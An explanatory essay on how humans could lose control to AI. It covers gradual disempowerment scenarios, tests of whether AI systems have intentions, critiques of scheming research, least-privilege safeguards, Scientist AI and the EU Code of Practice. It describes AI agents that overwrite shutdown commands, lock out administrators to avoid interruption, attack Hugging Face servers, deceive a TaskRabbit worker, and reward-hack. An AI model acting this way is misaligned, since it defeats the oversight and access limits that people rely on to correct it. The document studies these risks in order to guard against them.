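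The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was more serious. US share prices were already falling that afternoon when a large investment firm used a program to sell futures contracts tied to an index of leading shares. US regulators found that the firm had set the program to sell in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it sold.

This rule was risky because high volume didn't always mean plenty of buyers. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to each other. Suppose the selling program has to sell one contract for every ten that changed hands in the previous minute. If 10,000 change hands, it sells 1,000. If other programs then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, it sells 3,000, even if no one new wants to hold them.

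Share indexes fell by several per cent within minutes. As the fall spread from futures to shares, many firms' automated systems stopped trading, which left even fewer buyers. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for a few seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the sudden loss that afternoon.

The programs had goals, such as selling a set number of contracts or making a small profit on each trade, but none of those goals was to control the market or make it crash. Human intent is less clear, because US prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to fill. But he was trying to profit from price movements, not to take over an exchange.

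In Chin's terms, the selling program had a broken control loop, because it responded to volume but not price. People also could not respond fast enough. They regained control because somebody had already installed a pause and the market could stop for a few seconds without much harm, but a country's food supply would be harder to pause.

### Three accounts of how it could happen to a whole society

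In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the trouble will come from measurement. AI systems learn by trial and error, so they get better at whatever people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce *reported* crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. At first people will notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it with a better one. Christiano expects this repair work to eventually become too complicated for people to reason through, so they will hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. There may never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

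The first part of Christiano's essay is meant not to depend on systems that seek influence, which are the subject of the second part. Ben Pace's summary of the debate about the essay describes the systems in the first part as "just trying to do their jobs very well", so their goal is unrelated to control, at least at first. That may change, because Christiano also expects corporations to increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. An AI system that captured a regulator to raise profits would be seeking control as a means, so even this account might involve intent.

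In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, emphasized the process, describing chains of production that no single agent steers and that would carry on much the same if any one company dropped out. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, who call it a "production web". Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are also faster. Eventually the companies can supply each other without human workers or customers, and so have no commercial reason to look after people. Ash and Birch took a first step in this direction when their systems dropped the farms that were slow to confirm orders.

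Better measurements would help a good deal in Christiano's account but less in Critch's, because a company that measured the right things could still lose its business to competitors. But Christiano says his later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, is similar to Critch's. In it, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is still worse than he expects. Critch's personal estimate in 2024 was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The production web could be a real danger even if that figure is much too high.

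Kulveit and colleagues begin with the question of why institutions serve people at all. Voting and shopping are part of the answer, but they put more weight on the fact that institutions have always needed people. They apply this to three areas:

- In the *economy*, about 60 per cent of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the total. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and so have less influence over what firms produce.
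- In *culture*, ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea would no longer need healthy people to keep it going.
- The *state* needs taxpayers, soldiers and police, and some of them can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, with automated security forces, might go further the same way.

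Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state tried to correct the economy by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, people would become dependent on the state just as it stopped depending on them. They conclude that people could lose control without any deliberate action by AI systems, because people and institutions would be following their own incentives.

This account is broader than the other two and harder to test. The oil states are a useful comparison, but Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. A government that loses one reason to listen to its citizens still has others, especially where strong institutions existed before the oil money arrived.

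### Won't institutions adapt?

All three accounts assume that people will keep handing over decisions faster than they learn to manage the results. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute how fast this would happen. They argue that powerful inventions spread through an economy only as fast as people, organisations and laws can adapt, which often takes decades. Firms also have a commercial reason to keep AI systems under control, because mistakes can be expensive.

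The payments company Klarna is a good example for their side. It said that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and it cut back on hiring. The assistant answered routine questions quickly, but service got much worse in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company committed to hiring people again. Regulators also introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares within weeks of the Flash Crash. Humanity as a whole has corrected a serious problem at least once. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer, which began to recover after scientists detected the damage and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible.

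But in each of these cases people could see the damage, and the remedy didn't ruin whoever adopted it. Klarna could still find people who knew how to do the work. Kulveit argues that delegation would weaken the things people use to adapt, such as governments that need public support. Christiano adds that a country that slows down on its own will fall behind economically and militarily, much as Ash would have lost money by going back to human buyers.

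Slow adoption does give people more time to respond. If a tenth of Ash's buyers left each year instead of a fifth, the firm would have enough of them to check every order for about eight years instead of four. A government would have four more years to act, but the firms would still have the same incentives, so the outcome would change only if somebody used the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore quite strong against predictions of a sudden loss of control, but weaker against the claim that control could be lost gradually over decades. Chin and colleagues suggest giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, as a firm might promote an employee, and taking it back when the systems do worse than the people they replaced. This is good advice for a firm like Klarna, but it would help Ash only if the firm could afford to follow it.

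### Is this a takeover or just decline?

Another objection is that none of this is a takeover. A town whose only factory closes has lost control of its future, but nobody has taken the town over. If people gradually lose influence because they have organised their affairs badly, "decline" might be a better word.

In these accounts, decisions pass from people to systems. Ash's ordering system makes the decisions itself, unlike the programs that swamp courts with fake evidence. If systems like it made most of an economy's decisions, they would be ruling that economy. It is less clear that they would keep control of it, since people might succeed in taking it back.

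In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano discussed why people might fail to undo mass delegation to AI systems. He compared it to hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. People would have no other way to get the work done, and almost none of these workers would want to undo the change. He also said that this collective system could clearly stop anyone who tried. If AI systems did stop people, they would be seeking control by then, even if they hadn't sought it earlier, so this would no longer be a takeover without intent.

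The systems might not have to do anything, however. Only the prospect of empty shops stops Ash's directors from switching off their ordering system. A whole country that switched off such systems could go hungry, so dependence alone could make control extremely painful to regain. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but no longer decide much, and a worse one, in which they struggle to afford food and energy because AI systems can outbid them. People would have a reason to accept almost any hardship to reverse the worse outcome, and it's hard to say whether systems that never resisted could then keep control for long.

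Such a loss of control would be a takeover that neither the systems nor any person intended. No country has yet experienced anything like it. The closest thing to a real trial in these accounts is Klarna, which went back to hiring people when its service got worse.

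## Can intent be detected in an AI system, and does safety depend on it?

An ordering system that drops small farms and an agent that breaks into a server both do things nobody asked for. Most people would say that the agent meant to and the ordering system didn't. Others would say that neither meant anything, because a computer only follows instructions. Ada Lovelace made this argument in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, any intention behind a program's behaviour belongs to whoever wrote the program or the prompt.

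The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we ascribe intentions because doing so helps us predict behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its millions of calculations, but can predict that it will protect its queen because it "wants" to win. Dennett called this the intentional stance. If taking this stance lets us predict what a system does, and simpler descriptions don't, in his view we are entitled to say the system has the intention.

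A chess program follows instructions at every step, but this doesn't make the prediction any worse, so the first view is a weak objection to the second. A better objection is that people take the intentional stance too readily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that we credit animals and machines with beliefs and desires when they behave a little like us. We need a way to tell when that description is accurate.

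### Would it have acted differently?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed a counterfactual test for intent in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been certain anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In one of their examples, a woman waters her plants. She wouldn't bother if the plants were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

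In symbols, let U(a) be the value that the agent expects from the action it chose. Let U(b | o) be the value it would expect from some other action b if the outcome o were certain to happen anyway. The agent intends o if, for at least one alternative b,

U(b | o) ≥ U(a)

and no alternative would have been as good without securing o.

The AI agent in the earlier example has the job of freeing disk space. It gets 10 points for success and loses 1 point for each step it takes. It can delete a large folder, which happens to contain the files that administrators need to log in. Deleting the folder gives it 10 − 1 = 9 points, and doing nothing gives it 0. If something else was going to lock the administrators out anyway, those scores would stay the same and the agent would still delete the folder, so it doesn't intend the lockout. But if something else was going to free the disk space, the agent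 would get 10 points for doing nothing and would leave the folder alone, which shows that it does intend to free the space.

In a second case, the folder no longer contains the login files, but there is an even chance that the administrators will stop the job before it finishes. The agent can take an extra step to lock them out first. It gets 10 − 2 = 8 points if it does, and can expect only 5 − 1 = 4 if it just deletes the folder, so it locks them out. If something else were going to lock them out anyway, the agent would skip that step and get 9 points, so it intends the lockout. The administrators lose access in both cases, but the agent seeks control as a means only in the second.

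The test is more complicated when an agent has several reasons to act. Suppose an agent breaks into a server for storage and passwords, each worth 6 points, and loses 4 points by breaking in. It gets 12 − 4 = 8 points. If it were certain to get the storage anyway, it would get 6 points by staying out and 8 by breaking in, so it would still break in. The same is true of the passwords. Checking each outcome separately would therefore suggest that it intended neither. To avoid this, both definitions allow a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together, and use the smallest set that would have removed the agent's reason to act. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave more than one reason for joining in, so testing each reason separately might have missed all of them.

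The result also depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. In one of Halpern's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that also pays $1,000. Similarly, an agent that seizes a server might intend to get computing power if the alternative is to do nothing, but not if it could have had the same power by asking. Halpern accepts that people may disagree about which comparison is right.

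Ward and colleagues also corrected a fault in the earlier definition, under which an agent could intend things it knew it couldn't affect. They proved that under their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect something the agent values. Designers might therefore be able to prevent an intention by breaking either of these links.

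### Testing a system without knowing its goals

Nobody can read a point score like the one above from a large AI model, so Ward and colleagues proposed a version of the test that uses only behaviour. Researchers guarantee the outcome, run the system again, and check whether its behaviour changes.

They applied this to two AI players of CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained the first player on levels where the coin was always at the far right. With a coin directly in front of it, this player still ran to the right, so it had not been running there to collect the coin. The second player had trained on levels with coins in many places. With a coin in front of it, it stopped heading for the end of the level, so it did intend to get the coin. On levels with the coin at the far right, the two players would have looked much the same.

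Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. It gave no hints when the user's first message already contained "banana", but still gave them when the message contained "apple" instead. The test predicts this result if the model intended the user to say "banana" and had no such intention about "apple".

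The test worked less well in another trial, where GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The researchers meant to change only what the user knew, but the word "C-4" may also have helped GPT-4 recognize what the text was about. That is a more likely explanation for the refusal than the one the test implies if taken literally, which is that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

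A thermostat would pass the behavioural test too, since it stops heating if something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues grant that this version covers a very broad range of systems. They proved that it agrees with the original definition for a system that responds optimally to every change, and they think it fits other systems better the closer those systems come to responding optimally. It is unclear how close language models come. The test is still useful for comparing specific explanations of what a system did. For example, OpenAI's agents might have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer or mainly to find solutions. OpenAI could repeat the exercise on a sealed network, tell some of the agents exactly how the scorer works, and see whether they still attack.

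### Are AI systems consistent enough to have intentions?

The behavioural test also assumes that a system does roughly the same thing each time. If an agent locks out the administrators in six of ten runs, but in three of ten when they are certain to be locked out anyway, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 60 and 30 of 100 runs, it almost certainly wouldn't be.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they make mistakes. They split a model's error into two parts:

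error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the squared error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent should free 100 gigabytes. If it always frees 80, its squared error is 400, all from bias. If it frees 80 half of the time and 120 the other half, its average squared error is still 400, but all from variance. If it is equally likely to free 70 or 90, its average is 80, so the squared bias is 400, the variance is 100, and the error-incoherence is 100/500, or 20 per cent.

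If an AI system consistently pursued the wrong goal, its errors would show up as bias. To look for this, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually repeating each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more steps they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

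The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

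Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, AI may have difficulty taking over, because an agent that becomes more erratic as it goes along would struggle to carry out a long series of well-chosen actions. Keeping control of an environment that people want back probably requires such a series.

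However, incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable in every respect. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 30, incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training had pushed them towards wrong ones. They warn that bias could come to dominate where designers reward the wrong thing. Such mistakes are the usual explanation of reward hacking, and their work makes research on it look more important. The models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

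Agents might also correct one another. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, and Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help. They note that averaging is rarely possible for real-world actions, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt and try again. But agents can compare plans before acting, as some of those that attacked Hugging Face did. Most of the agents on the message board joined in, which is fairly consistent behaviour, though they were influencing one another.

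### What counts as evidence of scheming?

Many experiments have looked for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim. But when he reviewed the video recordings and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim may simply have learned that making a lot of signs brought food sooner.

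Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper comparisons, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in language that implies the models have beliefs and desires. One well-known anecdote is that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and did the browsing because the model couldn't.

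Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of shutdown experiments shows why comparisons matter. In one experiment, researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems and then to let themselves be shut down partway through. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model with two conflicting instructions might waver between them. It might waver just as much if it were told to recommend one dessert and also that another was better, and that would not be taken as a sign of a threat to humanity.

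Ward's test suggests a sharper comparison, in which researchers tell the model that another program will finish the maths problems whether or not the model is shut down. If the model then accepts the shutdown, it probably resisted earlier to get the problems done. If it still resists, it must have had some other reason, or none.

Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible. They point out that models learn from text full of human deceit, and that agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them. They are also right that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly needn't be one. But this is more reassuring about a model's character than about the consequences of its actions, because a model that can act on real servers could do just as much damage while playing a part.

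Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence more systematically, rating 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. For each study, three of them judged whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight properties. The exceptions were autonomous replication and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. They rated the evidence for situational awareness "weakly implausible", although more generous scoring could have reversed that.

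"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that the risk is small. No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. This may be unavoidable for some properties, because it would be irresponsible, for example, to test under real conditions whether a model escapes. However, Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, and studies that find nothing alarming seldom become influential, so their selection probably leans towards alarming results.

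The attack on Hugging Face came almost a year after the review's search for studies ended. Some of these criticisms don't apply to it, because nobody had written a scenario to tempt the agents into attacking and the systems they damaged were real. But most of the eight properties in the review are capabilities, so even excellent evidence for all of them wouldn't establish what any system intends.

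### Does safety work need a verdict on intent?

Engineers often don't have to decide whether an AI system means to cause damage, just as the judges in *United States v. Morris* didn't have to decide whether Morris did. Engineers can instead find out what the system can do or tends to do, or limit what it can access.

In capability tests, such as the replication tests, testers usually tell a system to do something dangerous and see whether it succeeds. The testers supply the goal, so the system's own intentions don't matter. If the system fails, and the testers drew out its full ability, then it probably can't do the task on purpose or by accident. If it succeeds, the testers learn that the danger is possible, but not how likely it is.

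Tests of propensity come closer to measuring intent, but they can also work by counting harmful actions. Testers give a system an opportunity to do harm, without instructing it to, and record how often it does. Rare behaviour may not appear in the test. If a system makes no attempt to get around its restrictions in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Over a million runs in ordinary use, that would be about 3,000 attempts. A system that can recognise a test might also behave better during it.

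Stix and colleagues instead concentrate on three things outside the model, because they think researchers don't yet understand capabilities and propensities well enough to rely on them. The *deployment context* is what people use the system for and where. Its *affordances* are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. Its *permissions* are what it is allowed to do with them. They recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, an old rule in computer security known as the principle of least privilege.

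The agent that frees disk space, for example, needs to delete temporary files, but it doesn't need internet access or permission to change the login files. Without that permission, it can't lock the administrators out by either of the routes described above, whether the lockout would have been a plan, a side effect or the result of a typing error in a script. Limiting permissions therefore has a great advantage over giving the agent better goals, which wouldn't rule out malfunctions.

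OpenAI's findings after the Hugging Face attack support adopting safeguards without first establishing an AI system's motives. The company reported that attacks on infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when its agents ran under production settings, the ones it uses for its products. It could measure that drop without knowing what the agents were thinking. But the figure is the company's own, and if there were many attacks to begin with, a hundredth of them may still be too many. The safeguards also have to be switched on, and they were off during the test.

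Intent becomes relevant again when the limits have gaps. Suppose an administrator mistakenly leaves one of 1,000 folders unprotected. A malfunctioning program that writes to a single folder at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing the unprotected one. An agent that wants to get around the restrictions can try all 1,000 in a few seconds. Stix and colleagues also worry that advanced systems could manipulate people into giving them more access.

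Engineers can design a system's limits as if it intended to get around them, even if they can't tell whether it does, much as a bank builds its vault without first deciding which customers are thieves. Uuk and colleagues agree that people could in principle control even a system with bad goals if the safety measures were good enough, but they add that researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable system. If none would, the system's propensities would matter a great deal.

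Limits also cost money, because an agent that can't do anything dangerous often can't do much that is useful. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to push people into granting wider access. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages those pressures carefully, and would then have to prevent every trigger indefinitely.

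Safety does not depend on proving intent, but knowing why a system acts as it does would still help people fix it. If an agent locks administrators out because they keep interrupting its work, they could let it finish or train it to accept interruptions. If it locks them out because the login files are in the wrong folder, they only need to move the files.

### Building AI without goals

If intent can't be measured reliably, developers might try to build systems that have none. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a Scientist AI, which, unlike an agent, would be trained to explain the world rather than change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data it had seen, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer.

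A system that only answers questions can still affect events. If it predicted that a candidate would lose an election, some supporters might stay home and make the prediction come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. They would also train it on an objective that doesn't depend on what its answers do in the real world. In Ward's terms, this breaks the links that an intention needs, because the system can't improve its score by influencing events.

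The system could help scientists choose experiments, or act as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The limit would have to depend on how many actions the agent took. If the guardrail allowed any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day just under that limit would cause serious harm about once a day.

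If the design works, it would prevent the kind of takeover that most writers on the subject worry about, in which a system seeks control because control helps with some other goal. The protection would be less complete for agents under the Scientist AI's guardrail than for the Scientist AI itself. Nobody has yet shown that a system this capable would stay free of goals, and Bengio and colleagues include several precautions in case agency emerges.

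Other routes would remain open:

- *People could still build agents.* Bengio and colleagues expect that some developers might do so despite the risks, and that others might release a self-preserving system deliberately. A guardrail protects only the people who use it.
- *People could turn the Scientist AI into an agent.* A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would be most likely to make a company richer, and carry out each answer. A guardrail could refuse such questions, but someone would have to keep it switched on.
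- *Worms don't need it.* An ordinary worm has no goal to remove, and the author of an adaptive one can use an open-weight model that already exists.
- *People could still hand over too many decisions.* Ash's directors could lose control of their firm by always following the advice of a system that wanted nothing.

Trustworthy advice might even make the last of these more likely, since people would have less reason to check it. But people could at least ask a Scientist AI what would happen if they took the decisions back, and it would have no motive to mislead them.

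### The EU Code of Practice

Regulators have to act before anybody settles these questions. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides developers on complying with the AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Developers who follow the Code have to assess and mitigate that risk. Stix and colleagues point out that the Code's definition doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, so it can cover less extreme events than definitions that require there to be no clear way to regain control.

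A developer can do much to assess and reduce the risk without deciding whether its model has intentions. It can test what the model can do and tends to do, and it can limit access. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to prioritise tests of deceptive behaviour over tests of what a model can report about itself, because the model may only be repeating things it has memorised. They also think regulators shouldn't demand the same standard of evidence for every risk. The causes of a loss of control are more complicated than those of many other risks, so the evidence may look weaker even when the danger is just as great.

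They also recommend that companies monitor models after release and report incidents. This would have helped with the break-ins of 2026, which people could investigate and recover from. But Uuk and colleagues warn that people might not detect the most severe kinds of loss of control at all, or might detect them too late to recover.
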